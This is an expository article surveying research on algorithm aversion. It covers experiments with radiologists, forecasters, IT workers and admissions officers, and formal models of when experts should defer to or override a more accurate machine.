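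Suppose a machine's forecasts of when a pump bearing will fail are always 4 days out. An engineer's forecasts are exactly right half the time and 10 days out the other half, for an average error of 5 days. Which forecaster seems better depends on how the penalty for an error *e* grows with its size:

| Penalty | Machine's average | Engineer's average | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*² | 16 | 50 | Machine |
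| *e* | 4 | 5 | Machine |
| √*e* | 2 | 1.58 | Engineer |

The square root represents diminishing sensitivity, because each extra day of error adds less to the penalty than the day before. The engineer's perfect forecasts then outweigh the bad ones.

If bearing failures were completely predictable, the best possible machine would always be right and the engineer could not beat it. Uncertainty makes the machine's perfect forecasts rarer, so people can believe they have a better chance of being exactly right. According to Chicago Booth's account of the experiments, people chose their own forecasts more often as uncertainty rose, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average. When two forecasting models had the same average performance, people preferred the one with more near-perfect forecasts, although it also made more large errors. But the hope of a perfect answer cannot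 explain all algorithm aversion, as the 2015 airline experiment showed.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found the same attitude to error in people's own predictions. In one of 16 studies, 250 people saw how many of the five petals were spotted on each of 35 flowers, then predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2 but the most common number was 5, and 68% of people predicted 5 or very close to it. A statistical model that minimises squared error, as many do, would predict 3.2, which can never be exactly right. In two other studies, people who were better with numbers were more likely to predict the most common value, so confusion is unlikely to explain this.

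This preference for near-perfect answers is a mistake when larger errors do more harm than smaller ones. If each day of error loses the same amount of production, the machine is the better forecaster. But if a repair crew can come on only one day, a forecast that is off by 4 days may be as useless as one that is off by 10, and the engineer in the example is better.

### When people and machines do better together

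Experts usually combine a machine's output with their own judgement, so the accuracy of the final decision also matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a correction for small samples.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46 against the people alone), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

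Experiments that used the same design and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 73% on either task. Against that baseline, people's overrides lost a net 4 correct answers per 100 on the hotel reviews and gained a net 17 on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, experts' overrides are most useful in tasks where the experts still outperform the machine, and become harmful as the machine overtakes them.

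People and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), but not when it was to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The small gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

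The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. People again did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. In their final check of the agents' work, the researchers reviewed only 30 papers at each stage.

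Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. Splitting the work may not have caused the improvement, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. Still, it makes sense for a program to measure every crack in a girder and an engineer to decide which ones to repair, if each is better at that part.

### Three engineering tasks

Engineering tasks differ on the same features:

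| Task | How objective | Consequences of an error | How predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cracks in X-rays of welds | High: a crack is there or it isn't | Grave in a pressure vessel | Fairly high if the image is clear |
| Forecasting a steel bridge's remaining life | Mixed: measurements plus judgement about future loads | Grave | Low |
| Designing a lighter bracket for an aircraft seat | Mixed: strength is measurable, but many designs would do | Grave if a weak bracket goes into service | High: engineers can calculate its strength |

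If engineers react as lay people do, they should resist the weld program somewhat because the stakes are high, but less than if the task were also subjective or unpredictable. Overriding the program would help only if inspectors could tell which of its verdicts were wrong. Designing the bracket is a creative task, and combinations of people and machines have done relatively well at those. An engineer can also test the bracket before anyone flies with it.

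The bridge forecast is likely to meet the most resistance, because an error could be grave, the outcome is uncertain, and an engineer may see every bridge as a special case, much as patients see themselves. Overestimating a bridge's life by 15 years is also much more dangerous than overestimating it by 2, so an engineer who prefers a forecaster with a better chance of being exactly right may be accepting a greater risk of a dangerous error.

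## Experiments with doctors, admissions officers and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online workers, and domain experts may react differently. Experts are better able to notice a machine's mistakes, but they may also be more confident in their own judgement and less willing to give it up.

### Forecasters who discounted all advice

The 1986 baseball experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen was an early sign that knowledge can make people less willing to use a helpful rule. But they used a questionnaire to measure knowledge of baseball, which is different from professional experience in making forecasts.

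Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals who made forecasts at work, mostly government employees and contractors, with 301 online workers. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally start to leave the EU before July 2017. They then saw advice described as coming from either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their answers.

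The online workers again gave the algorithm's advice more weight than identical advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the roughly 30% that is usual in such experiments. They therefore seem to have been averse to advice in general, not especially to machines. Logg and colleagues cite an earlier study in which practising lawyers also gave advice less weight than law students did.

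Ignoring advice appears to have made the professionals somewhat less accurate. The researchers scored each forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2 (certain and wrong), with an answer of 50% always scoring 0.5. The professionals and the online workers did about equally well when the advice was labelled as human. When it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the online workers followed it more and made better forecasts than the professionals.

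This loss is less certain than the discounting itself because it rests on only three events. The advice put the chance of sanctions at 12%, but the US imposed them two days before the deadline, so that forecast scored a poor 1.55. Across the three events, the advice averaged 0.68, worse than answering 50% every time. The two groups also differed in more than expertise. For example, all but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the online workers.

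### Moderate experience helped most

Comparing professionals with lay people doesn't show whether aversion grows over a career. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, studied 154 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company, who had up to 15 years of experience. They expected experience to make workers better at judging a machine's advice, quickly at first and then more slowly, but also less willing to take it. If both are true, workers with a moderate amount of experience should gain most from the advice.

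The workers fixed problems such as forgotten passwords and missing access rights, usually by finding and following one of about 7,000 sets of instructions. A new tool compared the wording of each request with past requests and listed the instructions most likely to work. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the workers this. A worker could either choose a suggestion, correct details such as the server address and let the tool carry out the steps, or reject all the suggestions and send the problem back for someone to solve by hand. In a four-hour session, most workers handled four problems by hand and near-identical versions of them with the tool.

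Overall, workers solved about the same share of problems with the tool as without it. Only those with moderate experience did significantly better with it. Workers with ten or more years of experience did about equally well either way, and those with three years or less did worse with the tool. Staff in different grades worked on different problems, but Allen and Choudhury found the same pattern when they looked only at the middle grade.

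Both the newest and the most experienced workers often rejected correct suggestions, apparently for different reasons. The newest workers seem to have avoided problems they found hard, since the ones they rejected took their colleagues an average of nine minutes longer than the ones the newest workers attempted. The most experienced workers rejected problems that were no harder than the ones they attempted. When workers used the tool, those with more experience tended to succeed more often, which suggests that the most experienced had the skill to use it well.

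In interviews, newer workers said they couldn't tell whether a suggestion was right, while senior workers worried about what else a fix might break. One with 13 years of experience said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook." Others said they would be held responsible if an important server went down. Allen and Choudhury suggest that this sense of accountability is easy to miss in a laboratory, where participants don't face the consequences of their decisions.

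The veterans' caution may have been more sensible than their scores suggest. Allen and Choudhury counted a problem as unsolved if a worker rejected the tool's solution, but in ordinary work the veterans could have solved it by hand, though this would have taken some time. The scores also didn't reflect how much damage a bad fix could do. And because the tool carried out the steps itself without showing them, a worker might have accepted its diagnosis and still refused to let it act. Allen and Choudhury could not separate distrust of the diagnosis from distrust of letting the tool act.

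### Radiologists with predictions and patient histories

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments with doctors, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients at Stanford University's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals, and about 60% had used AI tools before.

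Radiologists saw each X-ray by itself, with a machine's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both, depending on the experimental condition. The predictions came from CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, and gave the probability that each of several abnormalities was present. CheXpert had no access to the clinical history, which included vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes.

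Agarwal and colleagues used three versions of the experiment:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each condition.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the predictions and then again with them.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had the X-ray and the patient's history. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with these specialists. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

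The machine was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfectly separating patients who have a condition from those who don't. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own scored 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained information that the machine's did not.

Yet seeing the predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the average distance between their probabilities and the panel's verdicts by 4%, a small gain that shows they could use extra information.

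The radiologists gave the machine's predictions some weight. When the predictions were on screen, the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the machine's shrank by 18%. Before starting, they had read a summary of the machine's performance against other radiologists and seen its output for 50 example patients. In a survey at the end, only 16% called it inaccurate.

The average does not show the gains and losses in accuracy because they cancelled out. Radiologists became more accurate when the machine was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but made those who had already been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate.

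### Two mistakes in using the predictions

More information should not make a careful person less accurate on average. To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without predictions. They estimated how each radiologist's final probability depended on two things, the radiologist's earlier probability and the machine's evidence:

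log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(strength of machine's evidence)

Odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the machine's output is when the condition is present than when it is absent. Someone who worked out the strength of the evidence correctly and combined it perfectly with the odds would have *d* = 1 and *b* = 1. In the best-fitting model, *d* was 0.88 and *b* was only 0.26.

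Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of fluid in a lung (odds of 0.25), and the machine's output is four times as likely if there is fluid as if there isn't. Giving this evidence full weight would raise the odds to 1, or 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would reach only about 30%.

This underweighting cannot explain why the predictions did harm, because a radiologist who adjusts an assessment in the right direction, but not far enough, still does better than one who doesn't adjust it at all. Something else must have led some radiologists to adjust in the wrong direction.

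Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists treated the machine's prediction as a separate piece of evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. For example, a condition might affect 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow, and the machine gives a probability of 30%. If the machine usually gives 60% when such a shadow is a real sign of the condition, the radiologist should lower their estimate. A radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence will raise it instead, because 30% is well above 10%.

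The researchers sorted the readings by how this mistake would distort the machine's evidence, and compared radiologists' accuracy with and without the predictions:

| To someone who ignores the overlap, the evidence looks | Share of readings | Change in distance from the panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than it is | 25% | −0.095 (better) |
| Stronger than it is | 52% | +0.032 (worse) |
| As if it pointed the other way | 23% | +0.042 (worse) |

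The average distance was about 0.22, so these changes are substantial. Weighted by how common each group was, they almost exactly cancel out.

The explanation is less certain than the finding. Agarwal and colleagues did not include this model in the plan they registered before the experiment. It correctly predicts the direction of all three changes, but the changes it predicts are much smaller than those observed. In the first group, for example, it predicts an improvement of 0.018 instead of 0.095. Estimates of *b* also range from 0.25 to 0.53 across alternative models, although in all of them radiologists gave the machine too little weight. The researchers directly observed the fall in accuracy when the machine was unsure, so that finding does not depend on any of these models.

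If the explanation is right, encouraging radiologists to trust the machine more would be a poor remedy. It would correct the underweighting, but it would also push them further in the wrong direction in nearly a quarter of readings. They would need to know when the machine's output adds to what they have already seen, which they can't learn from a summary of its overall record.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore considered dividing the cases between radiologists and the machine. They calculated who should read each X-ray, given the machine's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of a missed diagnosis. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy left many cases to the machine alone and gave most of the others to a radiologist who could not see the prediction. Few went to a radiologist who could see it. Even when the researchers assigned an extremely high cost to a missed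 diagnosis, the policy involved radiologists in only about half of the cases. The researchers studied a classifier that gives probabilities, and they leave open whether the results extend to generative AI.

About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data in which neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. They also cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more. These findings suggest that expertise by itself doesn't make people worse at using machines. Overconfidence may matter more, and checking their past accuracy could in principle correct it.

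### Showing radiologists the record

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, let radiologists check the machine's record in this way, alongside their own. Only eight took part: four from the United States, three from Turkey and one from Italy. They looked for significant prostate cancer on MRI scans, a difficult task on which specialists often disagree. Biopsies had established the right answer for every scan.

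In the first round, each radiologist judged 75 scans alone, then saw the machine's verdict and the area it had marked, and gave a final answer. At least 30 days later, they saw a page of results from that round, showing their accuracy before and after seeing the machine's verdicts, the machine's accuracy, and how many of their changed answers had been right. They had to answer a question about the page before continuing. They then judged 100 scans with the machine's verdict on screen from the start.

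Fifty scans appeared in both rounds, which allows a direct comparison:

| | Overall accuracy | Cancers identified | Cancer-free scans identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone, first round | 62.5% | 81.2% | 53.7% |
| With the machine, first round | 65.7% | 85.9% | 56.2% |
| With the machine, after seeing the record | 64.7% | 87.5% | 54.0% |
| Machine alone | 70.0% | 93.8% | 58.8% |

None of the differences between the two assisted rounds was statistically significant. Across all the scans, radiologists' final answers agreed with the machine's 78.4% of the time in the second round, up from 75.5% in the first. This small rise may have nothing to do with the record, because the radiologists no longer had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, and half of the second-round scans were new. Chen and colleagues had no group that skipped the feedback page, so they could not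 separate these influences.

Overrides again reduced accuracy in the second round. Radiologists overrode the machine in 173 of 800 readings and were right in 61 of those 173, or 35%. Following the machine every time would have given 51 more correct answers. The radiologists' average rating of their trust in the machine also fell, from 3 out of 5 after the first round to 2.5 after the second, although a change of that size among eight people means little.

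The record may have been too short to persuade anyone. On average, the machine had been right on 52 of the 75 scans and a radiologist working alone on 47. A gap of five scans could easily be luck, and a radiologist who knew this would have had little reason to defer. A longer record might have had more effect, so this experiment is weak evidence against record checks in general.

The first round also suggests that the radiologists had some ability to pick out the machine's better answers. When the machine contradicted their first judgement, they changed their minds only 20% of the time. The machine was right in 78% of the cases where they changed their minds, compared with 56% of those where they didn't. But they changed their minds too rarely, since accepting every verdict would have raised their total from 397 correct answers out of 600 to 416.

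### Staged cases and real decisions

The radiologists in these two experiments judged old cases, so their decisions did not affect any patient's treatment. A major advantage of old cases is that researchers can score every answer, including those where the expert overrode the machine. In a hospital, a patient whom the radiologist clears may never have the test that would show whether the machine was right, so doctors can easily end up learning the outcome only in the cases where they chose to act.

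The disadvantage of staged cases is that participants aren't blamed for their mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues found that their radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read the same X-rays for Stanford, and that a bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference, so the participants seem to have made a realistic effort. But they weren't accountable for the results, and the senior IT workers gave accountability as a reason for rejecting advice. A doctor who could be sued for missing a tumour might override a machine's all-clear more often than one reading old images. The same fear could also make the doctor follow up more of the machine's warnings, so it is hard to say whether staged experiments make aversion look larger or smaller than it is.

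In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a US university to experiment on real decisions during its 2022 admissions cycle, when 19,545 people applied and about 5% got in. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on how likely past officers would have been to admit a similar applicant. The score was meant to help officers decide where to direct their attention, and it did not determine on its own whether anyone got in.

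Deliberately showing officers a bad score would have been unfair to applicants, so Lee and colleagues built two models of similar accuracy, one from a single year of past applications and the other from two years. The two models' scores differed for 73% of applicants, often by several points. Officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it was.

If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants who happened to get the higher of their two scores should have been admitted more often. They were only 0.42 percentage points more likely to be admitted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened, and there was no clear effect among applicants whom at least one model had scored 9 or 10.

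The result rules out effects much larger than one percentage point, but only about 4% of the applicants with differing scores got in, so a one-point advantage would still have raised their chances by about a quarter. The experiment also had no group of applications without a score, so it can't show whether having a score changed officers' decisions. Lee and colleagues note that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have used it but treated small differences as unimportant.

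Either way, it would be wrong to call this under-reliance. The officers could read essays and recommendation letters, and the models had no access to the letters. The officers were also trying to admit a varied class, a task with no correct answer for each applicant. The models predicted what earlier officers would have done, so an officer who departed from the score may have made a mistake or improved on past practice, and the admissions records can't show which.

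## Models of why an expert discounts a better machine

An expert who overrides a more accurate machine may have misjudged it, have information it lacks, or expect more trouble from one kind of error than from another. All three explanations predict the same low weight on the machine's advice, so researchers use models to work out what else each one predicts.

Antoniou, whose online experiment found no general preference for human answers, built it on a model with two sources of aversion. A person judging an answer combines what they believe about its source with whatever evidence they have about the answer itself. They approve it if

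expected quality ≥ *c*

where *c* is the discomfort of accepting a machine's work. If people are averse because they expect machines to do the job badly, better evidence about quality should make the aversion fade. If *c* is high, the aversion should persist however good the evidence is.

The same distinction applies to an expert's reasons for discounting the machine. Checking the record can correct a mistaken belief about who is more accurate, but it doesn't address any harm the expert suffers for following the machine, such as blame or lost respect.

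| Reason | Expect most discounting when | Evidence | Compatible with good judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Experts overrate their own accuracy | Several experiments | No |
| Harsher judgement of machine error | Experts have seen the machine err | Several experiments, with mixed results | Sometimes |
| Private information | The expert knows something relevant that the machine doesn't | Experiments on how well people use it | Yes |
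| Liability and blame | One kind of error brings a heavier penalty | Mostly interviews | Yes, for the expert |
| Professional standing | Others can see how often the expert follows the machine | A formal model and a field experiment | Yes, for the expert |
| Selective checking | Experts learn the truth only in cases where they act | A formal model | Partly |

Some plausible reasons for discounting a machine turn out to favour it. *Till Tech Do Us Part* tested whether fear of betrayal makes people avoid financial advisers, using an experimental market in which human and algorithmic advisers carried the same risk of betrayal. The fear made participants less willing to delegate to a human, which cut their earnings by 20%, but it had no such effect with an algorithm.

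### The weight a machine deserves

We can call an advice weight too low only if we know the right weight. In *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) credits late-1960s work by Reid and by Bates and Granger with the first general model for combining forecasts optimally.

Suppose an engineer and a machine both estimate the depth of a crack. Neither is biased, so their errors average zero. The engineer's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of *H* and the machine's a spread of *M*, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of *r*. If the final estimate gives the machine a weight of *w*, its average squared error is

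*V*(*w*) = (1 − *w*)²*H*² + *w*²*M*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rHM*

The error is smallest where the slope of this curve is zero:

−2(1 − *w*)*H*² + 2*wM*² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*rHM* = 0

Collecting the terms in *w* gives the best weight:

*w* = (*H*² − *rHM*) / (*H*² + *M*² − 2*rHM*)

Suppose the engineer's errors are twice as large as the machine's, with *H* = 2 mm and *M* = 1 mm. If the errors are unrelated (*r* = 0), the best weight on the machine's estimate is 4 / 5 = 0.8. The engineer's estimate still improves the combined one, because some of its errors cancel the machine's. If *r* = 0.5, the best weight is (4 − 1) / (5 − 2) = 1, and the engineer's estimate adds nothing.

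Here is the typical error (the square root of *V*) for several weights:

| Weight on the machine | Error if *r* = 0 | Error if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (engineer alone) | 2.00 mm | 2.00 mm |
| 0.3 | 1.43 mm | 1.57 mm |
| 0.5 | 1.12 mm | 1.32 mm |
| 0.8 | 0.89 mm | 1.06 mm |
| 1 (machine alone) | 1.00 mm | 1.00 mm |

An engineer who gives the machine the usual weight of about 0.3 does better than one working alone but worse than the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled experiments on people working with AI.

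When the correlation is above *M*/*H*, the best weight is greater than 1. At *r* = 0.8 it is about 1.33, so if the engineer estimates 16 mm and the machine 10 mm, the best combined estimate is 8 mm, lower than either. This can make sense if, for example, glare on the image pushed both estimates up, and pushed the engineer's further. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues seem to have made a mistake here, because they treated the machine's predictions as independent of what they had already seen.

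The formula is less useful in practice than it looks, because someone has to estimate *H*, *M* and *r* from past cases. Forecasters have long known that the best weights on old data often do badly on new data, while a plain average still does well. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) calls this the forecast combination puzzle and proposes a correction that makes such weights competitive again. An engineer with only a dozen past cases could therefore reasonably settle for a weight of 0.5, but that would be hard to defend after hundreds of cases in which the machine's errors were half the size of the engineer's.

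### Misjudging oneself or the machine

An overconfident expert uses too small a value for *H* in the formula. If the errors are unrelated, an engineer who gives the machine a weight of 0.3 acts as if their own errors had a spread of about 0.65 mm, a third of the true figure.

Overconfidence should make an expert give less weight to all advice, human or machine. The national security forecasters in Logg and colleagues' experiment did this, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were less willing to choose the model when they felt more confident in themselves. If overconfidence is the cause, showing experts their own record should help, but the experiment that tried this had only eight radiologists, too few to settle the question.

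Judging a machine's errors more harshly than a person's amounts to setting *M* too high. This should affect only how people treat the machine's advice, and only after they have seen the machine make mistakes. Prahl and Van Swol found this pattern, but it did not appear in the sandbag experiment.

The kind of error people see may matter as much as the number of errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier experiments, by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, in which people thought a machine less accurate if it had failed at an easy task than at a hard one. This is a sensible way to judge a human inspector, because someone who misses a crack that any trainee would spot probably misses fainter ones too. But a program might miss the same crack because of an unusual shadow and still be excellent at finding faint cracks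 in ordinary images.

An inspector would then be mistaken to conclude that the program is generally poor. But if the shadow caused the error, the inspector would be right to stop relying on the program for images with that kind of shadow, even after a single error, because the fault will recur.

### Information the machine lacks

Private information is the clearest rational reason to override the machine. It requires a different calculation, because the formula above gives the best constant weight across many cases, while an expert's extra knowledge may matter a great deal in one case and not at all in the next.

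Suppose a machine forecasts from vibration readings that a pump will last another 100 days, and an engineer who reads the same data less accurately guesses 80. Averaging the two gives 90, but the best estimate is still 100 because the engineer's guess adds no information. Now suppose the engineer also knows that the pump is about to start carrying gritty water, which will shorten its life by 40 days. The engineer's guess drops to 40 and the average to 70, but the best estimate is 100 − 40 = 60. Giving the machine a weight of 0.5 therefore relies on it too little in the ordinary case and too much in the unusual one.

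In an online experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own predictions with the algorithm's at a constant weight, whether or not they had useful private information, and this increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, knowing which variables the algorithm used helped participants decide when to depart from it and cut their errors by 25%. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging, so that they would depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, and this cut errors by 34%.

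An organisation can also change the question it asks its experts. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking them how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it doesn't use. In simplified models, the second question leads to more accurate predictions because people's forecasts contain random error. The pump engineer would answer "minus 40 days" and let the machine account for the vibration readings.

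When the machine gives a verdict instead of a number, the decision also depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a program passes a weld, and 2% of the welds it passes are in fact cracked. Missing a crack is 19 times as costly as repeating an inspection for nothing. The inspector should repeat the inspection if the chance of a crack is at least

1 / (1 + 19) = 5%

At 2%, the inspector should accept the verdict. But suppose the inspector knows that the welder used damp electrodes, which the program can't detect, and that among the welds the program passes, cracked ones are ten times as likely as sound ones to have been made with damp electrodes. The odds of a crack rise from 2 : 98 to 20 : 98, a probability of about 17%, and the inspector should override the program.

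About 83% of such overrides will prove needless. An inspector with that record may look stubborn, although each override was the right decision given what the inspector knew. We therefore can't infer bad judgement from how often overrides prove wrong without also considering the costs.

But extra information doesn't guarantee a better decision, as the comparisons of experts with formulas showed. Meehl's reply about the broken leg also applies to damp electrodes, because someone can count how many of those welds were cracked.

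### Blame and professional standing

The 5% threshold reflects the harm that errors do to the employer or the public, but the inspector may face different consequences. If missing a crack could end their career, an inspector might treat it as 99 times as bad as a needless inspection, which lowers the threshold to 1%. Since 2% of passed welds are cracked, the inspector will re-inspect every passed weld, and the program will save no work.

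An inspector who fears blame for missed cracks should reject the machine's all-clears and accept its warnings, whereas an overconfident inspector should reject both. In the Stockholm screening trial, radiologists dismissed most of the program's warnings, which would be surprising if their main fear was missing a tumour. They might have feared criticism for recalling too many healthy women, but the trial's figures can't establish that.

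Whether an expert follows a machine also depends on who gets blamed for errors. Experts have a reason to ignore the machine if they are blamed more for trusting it than for making the same mistake unaided, and a reason to follow it, even when it seems wrong, if overriding it attracts more blame. The senior IT workers interviewed by Allen and Choudhury worried about being held responsible for what the tool did, but interviews don't show how much such worries change behaviour. Angelova and colleagues report that American judges change how they use algorithmic recommendations when public scrutiny increases, but scrutiny rises around re-election, when the judges' incentives also change.

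Experts may also worry about looking replaceable. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) shows how this could lead a rational worker to reject good advice. In the model, half the workers are low-skill and less accurate than the algorithm, and half are high-skill and more accurate. Workers know their own type and want to seem high-skill. Their manager doesn't know their type, but sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and the outcome.

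Forecasts would be most accurate if low-skill workers always copied the algorithm and high-skill workers always gave their own view. Weitzner proves that this arrangement is unstable. If only high-skill workers disagreed with the algorithm, anyone who disagreed would be recognized as high-skill, so low-skill workers would start disagreeing too. In equilibrium, low-skill workers override the algorithm just often enough that overriding it is no better for their reputation than agreeing with it.

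In Weitzner's numerical example, low-skill workers are right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and high-skill workers 62%. Low-skill workers follow the algorithm in only about 1.5% of the cases where they disagree with it. The average accuracy of all workers is then 58.5%, which is worse than the algorithm alone and almost the same as without it. Ideal use of the algorithm would have raised the average to 61%.

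Overriding also becomes more common as the algorithm becomes less accurate, even while it remains better than the low-skill workers. A wrong override then harms low-skill workers less, and they can more easily pass for high-skill workers, who disagree with the algorithm more often. The model depends on some workers being better than the algorithm, because an override would no longer be a sign of skill if managers knew that the algorithm was better than everyone.

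One prediction is that workers will follow a machine more if nobody can see them doing it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested this by hiring 450 US freelancers on Upwork to categorise images with AI recommendations. They earned $10, and 30% of them would be invited back for $20 on the advice of a human-resources specialist. Some workers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's.

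Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when switching was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% in private to 76.4% under observation. Observed workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing which recommendations to accept.

Because everyone knew that Almog had told the specialists to judge only how accurate a worker would be at the same AI-assisted task, workers should have had little reason to hide their use of the AI. The effect might therefore be larger in an ordinary workplace, where standards are vaguer. Telling workers that the specialist had heard about their good track records made no difference.

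Almog also let workers choose whether the firm's public feedback on their profiles would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also reveal whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

Their worry had some basis. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they marked a colleague down slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong, even though they earned more when paired with an accurate colleague. A worker who expects such treatment can sensibly follow the AI less, even though this hurts the employer. But people in the private group also used the AI imperfectly, so concern about appearances is only part of the explanation. The workers were freelancers on a half-hour job, and a surgeon or bridge engineer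 might have more reputation to protect, or might feel secure enough not to care.

### Learning only from the cases where one acts

An expert with no fear of blame and no bias against machines can still fail to discover that a machine is better. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the true answers adjusted their reliance to a language model's accuracy over a few rounds. But at work, experts often learn the true answer only if they do something to find it, such as ordering a biopsy or cutting open a part.

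de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, built a model of an expert in this position. The machine is either better or worse than the expert, who doesn't know which. Each case then goes through four steps:

1. The expert forms a judgement about whether the case calls for action, and sees the machine's recommendation.
2. The expert combines the two, giving the machine more influence if it seems likely to be the better kind.
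3. The expert acts if the chance that action is needed reaches a threshold set by the costs of each mistake.
4. If the expert acts, the truth comes out and the expert uses Bayes' rule to update the belief that the machine is better. If the expert doesn't act, the truth stays hidden and the belief stays the same.

This can go wrong. In an illustrative case, 50 of every 1,000 parts are flawed. The better machine would flag 45 flawed parts and 50 sound ones, and the worse machine 30 flawed parts and 190 sound ones. The inspector alone would flag 38 flawed parts and 95 sound ones. As with the weld, the inspector opens any part with at least a 5% chance of a flaw.

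With these numbers, an inspector who is more than 92% sure of having the better machine opens exactly the parts it flags. An inspector who is less than 18% sure relies only on their own inspection. In between, the inspector opens any part that either they or the machine picks out.

Suppose the machine really is the better one and the inspector is following it. Each result the inspector sees multiplies the odds that the machine is the better one by the rate at which the better machine produces that result, divided by the rate at which the worse machine does. A correct flag multiplies the odds by 45 / 30 = 1.5.

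| Machine's verdict | Parts | Effect of each on the odds | Does the inspector see the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 45 | × 1.5 | Yes |
| False alarm | 50 | × 0.26 | Yes |
| Correct all-clear | 900 | × 1.18 | No |
| Missed flaw | 5 | × 0.25 | No |

All 1,000 results together would be overwhelming evidence that the machine is the better one. But the inspector sees only the flags, and the false alarms damage the machine's reputation more than the correct flags improve it. The machine's great strength is that it leaves sound parts alone, which the inspector doesn't see because nobody opens those parts.

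The inspector's belief in the machine therefore falls, until the inspector stops following it and opens parts by eye. This is a fairer test of the machine, which would have cleared about 90 of the 95 sound parts that the inspector now opens needlessly. The inspector's belief recovers and the inspector goes back to opening the parts the machine flags, until the false alarms lower that belief again. This cycle can repeat forever without the inspector ever dismissing or fully accepting the better machine.

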